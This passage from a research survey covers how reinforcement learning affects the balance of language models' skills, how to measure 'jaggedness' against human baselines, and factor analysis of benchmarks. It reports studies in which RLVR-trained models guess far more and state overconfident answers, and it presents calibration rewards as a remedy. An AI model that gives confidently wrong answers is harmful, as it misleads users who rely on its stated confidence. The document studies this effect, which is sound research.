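TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_mathematics.

An index below 0 means the other skills fell, and one between 0 and 100 means they rose by proportionally less than mathematics. The RL model's index was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for tasks needing little reasoning. But tests where the model started with a low score weigh heavily in the index. On one reading test, the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a 182% gain that accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the 29.3.

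RL probably does less damage than supervised training because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's word probabilities much less, and that many of the words it shifted were logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Supervised training also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, measured the balance of skills more directly. They searched large public datasets for questions that each test one of five skills: calculating, listing every case, simulating a process, recalling a fact and spotting an error. They plotted each model's scores on a radar chart with one spoke per skill. The charts for supervised models had sharp spikes and dips, which they call jagged, while those for RL models were rounder. For example, a 4-billion-parameter supervised model scored about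 three times its starting level at spotting errors, but below its starting level at listing cases and simulating.

RL seems to produce more balanced models than supervised training on the same mathematics, but this comparison doesn't show whether RL makes a model more or less balanced than it was before. Bai and colleagues reused the 14-billion-parameter models from Huan's experiment, so their study is partly a closer look at the same training runs. They judged balance by the shape of the charts rather than by a computed measure. The charts also have no human scores, so a model whose chart looks round could still have a very unusual profile.

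### What gets rewarded

An experiment that changes the practice problems often changes the reward too, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the other skills. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 questions from many subjects or 5,000 open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from an answer checker or from a reward model trained on people's preferences. Chat requests have no known answers, so they could only use the reward model. Two of the tests were MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval, in which another model judges conversational answers:

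| Practice and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

The model's performance in mathematics and code each improved by about the same amount regardless of the training tasks or reward. Its conversation improved a great deal only when it trained on open-ended requests with a reward model. A larger model trained with the same recipe showed the same pattern. The pattern also held with a second judge, although that judge gave much lower scores.

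Better formatting explains little of the gain on MATH500. Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the original model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, while 26.6% had faulty reasoning. Training cut the share with faulty reasoning to about 20%. Formatting may matter more on other tests. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter version of the model scored 32.9% on a coding test where the 4-billion version scored 58.5%, a gap that is unlikely to reflect their real ability to write code.

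Training the model on mathematics with a checker also made it better at conversation. Its AlpacaEval score rose by more points than its MATH500 score. But the same amount of training on chat would have produced an AlpacaEval score about twice as high. Training only on checkable tasks mostly meant that the model missed a larger improvement in conversation, which would be easy to mistake for damage.

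Mathematics training did cause damage when it came after chat training, once the model had already learned to converse well. A further round of mathematics with a checker lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, though its score on a second conversation test stayed level.

### A guarantee, and its limits

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) sought a mathematical proof that a trained model will do well on new problems and hasn't just memorised answers. They reasoned that if the change training makes to a model can be written in very few bits, it has no room to store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems.

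They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RL, then taught a second copy to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, which they rounded coarsely. For mathematics, the whole change took C = 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems is no lower than the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m] + √[ln(3/δ) / 2m₀],

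where m is the number of training problems, m₀ is the number sampled to measure accuracy and n is the number of attempts at each. With m = 456,285, m₀ = 4,096, n = 64 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 8.6 percentage points and the second about 2.2. The true accuracy is therefore very likely within 11 points of the measured one. In all four subjects they tried, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's, by 9 to 51 points.

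This guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it doesn't directly show whether training on mathematics helps with law. To test such transfer, Zhu and colleagues ran each trained model on the other three subjects. In nine of the 12 pairings, the guaranteed accuracy was above the original model's. Training on mathematics helped in every other subject, and improved accuracy on general knowledge by 25.9 points. The worst result came from training on database queries and testing on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the original model's. The guarantees are about 2.4 points lower than the measured accuracy, so the measured loss in that pairing was under 2 points.

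These results look much better than those of Hu and colleagues. The method may explain some of the difference, because such a tiny change to a model can disturb its other skills only so much. The scoring may also contribute. An answer to a general-knowledge question counted only if the model put it in a box, as it had practised doing in mathematics, while the database task used another format. A higher general-knowledge score could therefore come from better knowledge, better use of the box, or both.

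### Agents

The clearest losses come from agents. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop (finding a product in an online shop), ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (laboratory experiments) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target).

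Training in one environment usually improved performance there a lot and reduced it in the others. Training on household chores, for example, cut success in the online shop from 34.4% to 15.2%. Across two starting models, 16 of the 18 scores in untrained environments fell. However, the lost skills may have been unusually fragile because they were so new. The first starting model could barely use the shop before a short round of RL there.

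Some environments did less harm than others. Liu and colleagues ranked the trained models by success in each environment they had not trained in, then added up the ranks, so a lower total is better:

| Training environment | Characters per description | Steps per attempt | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
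| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues found that models best kept their skills in other domains when they were trained in environments that involved a lot of reading and long plans. Realism didn't explain the differences, since training on box-pushing did less harm than training on realistic chores. With only four environments, many other explanations would fit the results equally well, and the researchers call this evidence indicative.

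The researchers tested one part of the explanation by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions. Success in the shop after training on chores was 23.8% instead of 15.2%, still well below the original 34.4%. This is stronger evidence that richer descriptions help, because the task itself stayed the same. Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other skills.

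### Guessing and overconfidence

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may also affect how often a model answers "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns an average reward of 0.1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours guessing.

A related problem is poor calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy improved during training on mathematics, but the paper's measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained by RLVR as systematically overconfident and notes that software that filters answers by stated confidence will let confident mistakes through.

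Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call such side effects the "RLVR tax". They compared models on factual questions, using the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and took

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model that says 90% and is right half the time has an error of 0.4. They computed accuracy and calibration only on questions that all the models in a family had attempted:

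| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, supervised reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, supervised reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

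All the reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered. But the supervised models guessed about as much as the RL models of the same size, so rewards for correct answers can't be the only direct cause of the guessing. The supervised models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and may have learned to guess from them.

Calibration got worse in the smaller models but improved in DeepSeek-R1, the only large one. R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its training also included supervised stages, so RL may not explain all of the improvement. Tu and colleagues add that R1's accuracy on the extra questions it attempted was modest. A user who wants a model to refrain from answering when unsure could reasonably prefer V3.

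They also warn that reasoning training can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, especially in long answers, but the evidence is mixed. In Huan's experiment, RL on mathematics left the score on an instruction-following test almost unchanged, at 70.0 compared with 69.2, while supervised training lowered it to 42.3.

Overconfidence isn't an unavoidable price of RL, because developers can reward honesty about uncertainty. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a term based on the Brier score, a penalty of (q − c)² where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, the average penalty is

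p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. A model that is right 30% of the time expects a penalty of 0.57 if it claims 90% confidence and 0.21 if it claims 30%. Using a related method that also trains confidence directly, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in both mathematics and code.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a single subject, sometimes for only a few hours. The leading companies train far larger models on many kinds of tasks, and they don't publish the comparisons that would show how well the results apply to those models. That depends on which features of the small experiments caused the results.

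Losses are the least likely to carry over, because they seem to depend heavily on training one subject at a time. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on mathematics after science lowered the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%. Mixing the subjects avoided most of this:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
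| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

One model trained on the mixture performed about as well as three specialist models. Similarly, when Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with chat requests and used a reward model for both, their model kept its gains in mathematics and made most of the possible gains in conversation.

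Training on a mixture of tasks protects only the skills in the mixture, though. Before the RL, Liu and colleagues gave one starting model supervised practice in three of the four environments. Its skills in those three then held up much better, but its skill at Sokoban, the environment left out, became more fragile. After RL in the online shop, its success at Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, whereas the starting model without the supervised practice stayed at about 12.5%. A company that tests its models on hundreds of benchmarks would probably notice a loss on any of them and add data to repair it, but it could easily miss a decline in a skill that nobody tests.

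The widening gap is more likely to carry over. It appeared with different algorithms and starting models, and in many cases where the other skills also improved. Longer training could widen it further. In Hu's mathematics run, the gap stopped growing only once training began repeating problems, and a large company can keep supplying new ones. But companies also use reward models, which Yin's results suggest would narrow the gap in conversation and similar work.

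The evidence therefore best supports the claim that RL has widened gaps between skills, at least between those that developers train heavily and those they don't. It doesn't support a general claim that RL makes other skills worse, although some narrow or badly ordered training clearly does. The widening was measured in benchmark scores, and it makes models more jagged only where the trained skills were already at least as strong as the others, relative to human performance.

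None of these experiments asked anyone to predict where a model would fail, so it is mostly untested whether failures have become harder to foresee. Overconfidence would make them harder to foresee by removing a useful warning that the model may be wrong. But the results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a large model can get better at giving that warning even as it attempts many more questions.

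## Scoring a model's skills against a human baseline

Researchers need human scores on the same tests to find out whether training has made a model more jagged, but most of the reinforcement learning experiments lacked them. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring how far a model's score is from the human average on each task, and then how much those distances vary from task to task.

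### From test scores to a jaggedness index

A researcher must first decide which skills to compare. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists' lists have about ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to fit on one chart. But a good score on an ability test may not predict how useful a model is in practice.
- Practical skills, such as writing and coding. Users can interpret these more easily, and many benchmarks already test them. But complete lists are very long (the European Commission's has about 14,000 skills), and any short selection is partly arbitrary.
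- Deployed impacts, meaning the tasks for which people actually use models. This may suit policymakers best, but the mix of tasks changes with the economy, and researchers can only observe it afterwards.

The researcher then tests the model and a group of people on N tasks. For task i, let x_i be the model's score, μ_i the mean human score and σ_i the standard deviation of the human scores. The model's z-score is

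z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i,

so a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above the human mean. Models can be so far ahead of people on some tasks that one result would swamp the rest. Morris and colleagues therefore clip each z-score at a limit C in both directions:

z′_i = max(−C, min(C, z_i)).

With C = 3, for example, a z-score of 8 counts as 3. The clipped scores together form the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation,

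J = √[(1/N) Σ (z′_i − z̄′)²],

where z̄′ is their mean. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and reaches its maximum, C, if half the tasks are at +C and half at −C. The change from one version of a model to the next is

ΔJ_t = J_t − J_(t−1),

where t numbers the versions. A negative value means that the newer version is smoother.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with the 2025 AIME and ARC-AGI-1. The AIME is marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

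| | Human mean | Human SD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02)/2 ≈ 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91, so ΔJ is about −0.60. The mean z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38. Gemini improved on both tests, and its scores became less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles.

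The tests' maximum scores made some of this smoothing almost inevitable. Full marks on AIME correspond to a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had room to gain 0.51 in mathematics but 2.59 on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, although nobody could score higher on either. J can therefore fall because a model has few marks left to gain on its best test.

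It is also hard to tell whether a J of 0.91 is high, because most people would have a J above 0 too. If human scores on two tests have a correlation of r, the gap between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). If r is 0.5 and scores are normally distributed, about 7% of people would have a gap at least as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about 0.3% would have one at least as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The real correlation may differ, but the calculation shows why a study should report the J of individual people alongside the model's.

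### How the choice of method changes J

Clipping can make two very different skills look equal. If a model's raw z-scores are 3 and 8, J is 2.5 without clipping and 0 with C = 3. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people (z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1), or using a measure of spread based on medians, which extreme values affect less. Tying C to a percentile makes it easier to interpret, but clipping still hides every difference beyond it.

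Clipping also hides differences at the bottom of the scale. In the visual exam where models had to trace ropes and count fields, three people averaged 96.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%. If the human standard deviation were 3 points, a model that scored 87% would have a clipped z-score of −3, and so would GPT-5.5. Reporting the unclipped scores too would show the difference.

J also depends on who is in the human baseline. In the Gemini example, the mathematics baseline comes from students who qualified for a selective contest, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more general group, so one standard deviation means something different on each test. If the mathematics baseline instead came from ordinary adults who averaged 0.5 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would be 12.7, clipped to 3, and its J would be 2.01 instead of 1.50. Morris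 and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration and don't endorse these benchmarks.

Other comparisons also mix baselines. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares models with experts on graduate-level science questions and with generalist doctors on diagnosis. For household chores and office tasks, it sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do them. The chart includes a warning against comparing scores across rows. An assumed score of 100% also has no standard deviation, so nobody could use it to calculate a z-score.

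The choice of tasks matters just as much. If a share q of the tasks have one z-score and the rest have another, then

J = gap × √(q(1 − q)).

Adding a second mathematics test on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores 1.99 would lower its J from 1.50 to 1.42. With nine such tests and one set of puzzles, its J would be 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the original example, even though the model would be no better at the puzzles. There are many benchmarks in mathematics and code, so an index that used whatever tests were available could easily have this problem.

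Finally, J uses one average score per task, so it misses instability within a task, as well as cases where a model fails easy items but solves hard ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a failure in which a model is right on one prompt and confidently wrong on a similar one. A model could fail this way constantly and still have a J of 0.

### An IQ test given to six models

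As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published J for a large set of tasks. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested six models, all since superseded, on 11 parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, an IQ test that clinicians use widely. Trained clinical psychologists marked the answers by the test's usual rules.

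The test comes with norms for people, which puts all 11 parts on the same scale, with a human mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A score of s therefore has a z-score of (s − 10)/3. For example, GPT-4o scored 16 for vocabulary, a z-score of 2, and 6 for balancing shapes on scales, a z-score of −1.33. The study doesn't calculate J, but its scores give these values with C = 3:

| Model | Mean z-score | J |
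|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.55 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 2.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.09 | 2.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.64 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.36 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.03 | 2.18 |

These values are very high, since J can't exceed 3. If people's scores on the 11 parts had an average correlation of 0.5, a typical person's J would be about √((1 − 1/11)(1 − 0.5)) ≈ 0.67. The models' values are three to four times that. Gemini 1.5 Flash is the most striking case because its mean is almost exactly that of an average person, yet it scored in the top 0.1% for general information and the bottom 0.1% for completing visual patterns.

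All six models scored high on most of the verbal and memory parts and low on the visual parts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest J mainly because it scored 10, the human average, for the scales problems and 8 for visual patterns. But like every other model, it scored 1 for spotting what was missing from a picture.

These values depend heavily on the four visual parts. Without them, GPT-4o's J would drop from 2.56 to 0.53. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues left out the parts that require people to draw or handle blocks. Language models have no hands, so they would presumably get the lowest possible score on those parts, and it is debatable whether that should count as jaggedness.

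The test is also too easy at the top. The longest lists of digits have eight or nine items, so a model that could reverse a list of ten would get the same score as one that could reverse a thousand. To avoid this, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a harder set of nine tests, with lists of up to 1,600 items. Some of the percentages for Google's models were:

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
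|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Visual patterns | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Spotting what is missing | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

The two kinds of algebra puzzle use the same mathematical framework, so the difference in scores is a good measure of how much the pictures lower performance. The gap was 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's abstract says models' ability to organise what they see stayed "largely stagnant" and suggests this may reflect a fundamental limit of their design. The paper's own later results make that look doubtful, although the picture tests are small. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95% confidence interval for spotting what is missing runs from 65% to 90% and just overlaps the interval for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

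The harder tests have no human scores, so J can't be calculated for them. Models are beginning to reach the maximum score even on these tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on all four memory tests.

*CogBattery* (2026) covers many more models, 54 from 23 families, and compares them with people on a range of psychological tasks. But the human data for each task come from the study that introduced that task, so an index based on these data would mix different groups of people, as the Gemini example does.

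### People, tasks and error bars

A sound index would need human scores from one clearly described population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They should get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system.

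The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. But internet access turns a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching, for both people and models. Researchers will have to decide which tools to allow in each test.

An expert baseline needs just as much detail. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which placed human groups and AI models on a common scale, notes that some of the experts whom leading models beat had limited time to take the benchmarks. A model that matches these experts is as accurate as they are on a particular set of closed-ended questions, which is much less than being able to do their jobs. Poor baselines are also common. *Position* (2025), which calls for more rigour and transparency in such comparisons, reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings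 in how researchers collected them.

The researcher must also justify the sample of tasks. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability with several tasks that vary in format and in difficulty for people, and keeping the questions private so that models can't have seen them in training. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one test will decide the result, but it doesn't settle how many tasks each ability should get. The researcher could draw tasks at random from a fixed list, such as the 232 work activities in a US government database, or weight tasks by how often people give them to a model. These methods could give quite different values of J, and which is better depends on whether the researcher cares about the whole economy or about current users.

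Error bars matter more for J than for an ordinary average. Random errors partly cancel out in an average, but they make z-scores look more spread out, which tends to raise J. Suppose a model is exactly as good as people on each of many tasks, but each z-score has a standard error of 0.25. Its measured J will be about 0.25 instead of 0.

Errors of that size are realistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, or 88%. If we treat the 30 questions in the year's two papers as a random sample of possible questions, that percentage has a standard error of about 6 points, or 0.25 human standard deviations. The people are also a sample, and the model may give different answers if it takes the test again. A small ΔJ could therefore easily be noise. To check, a researcher could resample the questions, people and runs many times, recalculate J each time, and report an interval showing how much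 it varies.

Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms instead of a z-score. Percentages are easier to understand and don't assume any particular distribution of human scores. But they have the same drawback as clipping, because a system that beats everyone gets 100% no matter how far ahead it is. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and the team is still developing tests for abilities that existing benchmarks cover poorly, such as attention and learning.

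### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already published profiles of real models. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists worked out from which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They pick ten broad abilities and give each one 10% of the total:

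| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories and for avoiding invented facts, which counts towards memory retrieval. GPT-4 also scored zero for seeing and hearing because the version tested couldn't process images or sound. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues shows profiles for only these two models, so 57% is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

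For these scores, evaluators judge whether a model can do a collection of tasks. Full marks mean the level of a highly proficient adult, whereas a z-score measures distance from a measured average. GPT-5 gets the full 10 for mathematics, and a model that proves open conjectures would get the same score. The profile exposes weaknesses well, but it can't show how far a model's best skills exceed those of people.

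The equal weights are also open to objection. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. If we merged the three and averaged their scores, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 65%. The weights within each ability are debatable too. For example, transcribing speech counts for 4% of the total and planning for 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, points out that psychologists developed the theory of human abilities long before anyone used it to judge AI. But adapting the tests, weighting them and setting the pass mark are new decisions, which researchers should disclose.

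Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking an average at all, because strong skills can then make up for the complete absence of others. He replaces it with a family of means,

M_p = [(1/n) Σ s_i^p]^(1/p),

where s_1 to s_n are the ability scores and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and lower values penalise weaknesses even more. For GPT-5, M_p is 58% at p = 1 (one point above the original total), 16% at p = 0 and about 0% at p = −1. Fourati's final score averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

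The objection is a good one, but the new figure of 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one thousandth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31% rather than 16%, yet no test of memory could distinguish between a score of one thousandth and one millionth. He also points out that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, where it scored between 10% and 18%. But the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 results measure different things, so there is no particular reason why they should agree.

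Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to form memories, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. This is better than any single formula because a reader can see which skill is missing and decide how much it matters for the job. J should also be published with the full profile.

### Tests made for people

A test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. Repeating a list of digits backwards is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in mind, whereas a language model has the whole list in its input while it writes the answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored in the top 0.1% for working memory on the IQ test, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 2 out of 10 for an ability also called working memory. These are different versions of the model, but the difference between the tests is larger. The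 IQ test used short lists of digits and letters and some arithmetic, while the ten-ability list includes remembering sounds, images and long videos.

People who are good at one kind of memory task are often good at others, so a few tasks can stand in for the whole ability. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that abilities are related in the same way in models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) applies the same z-score formula to personality questionnaires, using a public dataset of about a million human responses. It also avoids assuming that a questionnaire measures the same trait in models as in people, and uses the z-scores to describe where a model's answers fall among people's.

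Burnell and colleagues respond that their framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. This answers part of the objection, because a researcher can calculate J just by giving people and models the same tasks and marking them the same way. But calling a group of tasks "working memory" and expecting the score to predict performance elsewhere requires further evidence. Lists of practical skills are less exposed to this problem, because a working program is useful however the model produced it.

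Skills that people don't have at all pose a further difficulty. Burnell and colleagues mention generating images directly and perceiving the world through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. If everyone scores zero on a task, the human standard deviation is also zero and the z-score is undefined. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and want a method that gives a finite value in such cases. Setting the value at C would do that, but it would show only that the model is ahead, not by how much. They also accept that lists of human abilities may lead researchers to overlook non-human skills.

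Their main defence of the human baseline is practical, since many worries about safety and usability are about how models differ from people. This is convincing for an employer deciding which of a colleague's tasks to hand over to a model, or for a user who expects a system that is very good at mathematics to have common sense as well. It is less convincing for a developer trying to find out which of two training methods produces the more reliable model.

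For that purpose, researchers can compare models with each other, as Galatzer-Levy and colleagues do with their harder tests, or rate how demanding each task is without reference to any group of test-takers. But comparing models with each other can hide a weakness they all share. All six models in the IQ study got the same very low score for spotting what was missing from a picture, so a comparison among them would rate them all as average at it.

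## Whether one general ability explains benchmark scores

Although models' abilities look very uneven compared with people's, a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on others too, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the model that does better on a coding test will also do better on a typical test from another category about three times in four. For two tests in the same category, it is about four times in five.

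These correlations are the strongest statistical argument against calling AI capability jagged. If one number predicts how well a model does on almost any test, the model's strange failures may be noise. The idea of a general ability comes from research on human intelligence. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. In that sense, a model could have a strong general ability and still lack many skills that people have.

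### How factor analysis works

Psychologists study such correlations with factor analysis. Applied to AI models, it goes roughly like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column so that the models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Look for a hidden quantity, called a factor, that would produce these correlations if every test depended on it to some degree. A test's correlation with the factor is its loading, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for.
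5. Remove what the first factor explains and look for another in what is left.
6. Repeat the process on random numbers, and keep only the factors that are larger than those the random numbers produce.

Principal component analysis is a close relative. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If n tests all have a correlation of r with each other, the first component captures a share of

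[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

With ten tests and r = 0.7, for example, the share is 73%. With ten unrelated tests it is 10%.

Several studies have found one dominant factor in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variance on each test. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component also explained 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish.

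In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. But a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly, and the researchers had to add a weaker one related to knowledge, reading and writing. In the paper's subtitle, they ask whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. In people, achievement means what they have learned. It could also produce a general factor in language models, because a model trained on more text of every kind would do better on every test.

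In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies disagree like this because factor analysis only works if the tests cover most of the relevant kinds of ability. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

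### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis needs a fairly full table, which is hard to get for AI. Researchers stop using a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the table. An earlier combined measure by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) relied on a relationship between performance and the computing power used in training. Ho and colleagues make no such assumption. They give each model m an ability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, so that

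score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In the published estimates, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high effort, has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, they should score about 31% and 79%. With a slope of 6, they should score about 8% and 98%, so the benchmark would go from nearly impossible to nearly solved between the two releases.

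A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Only the differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and now uses 41 benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

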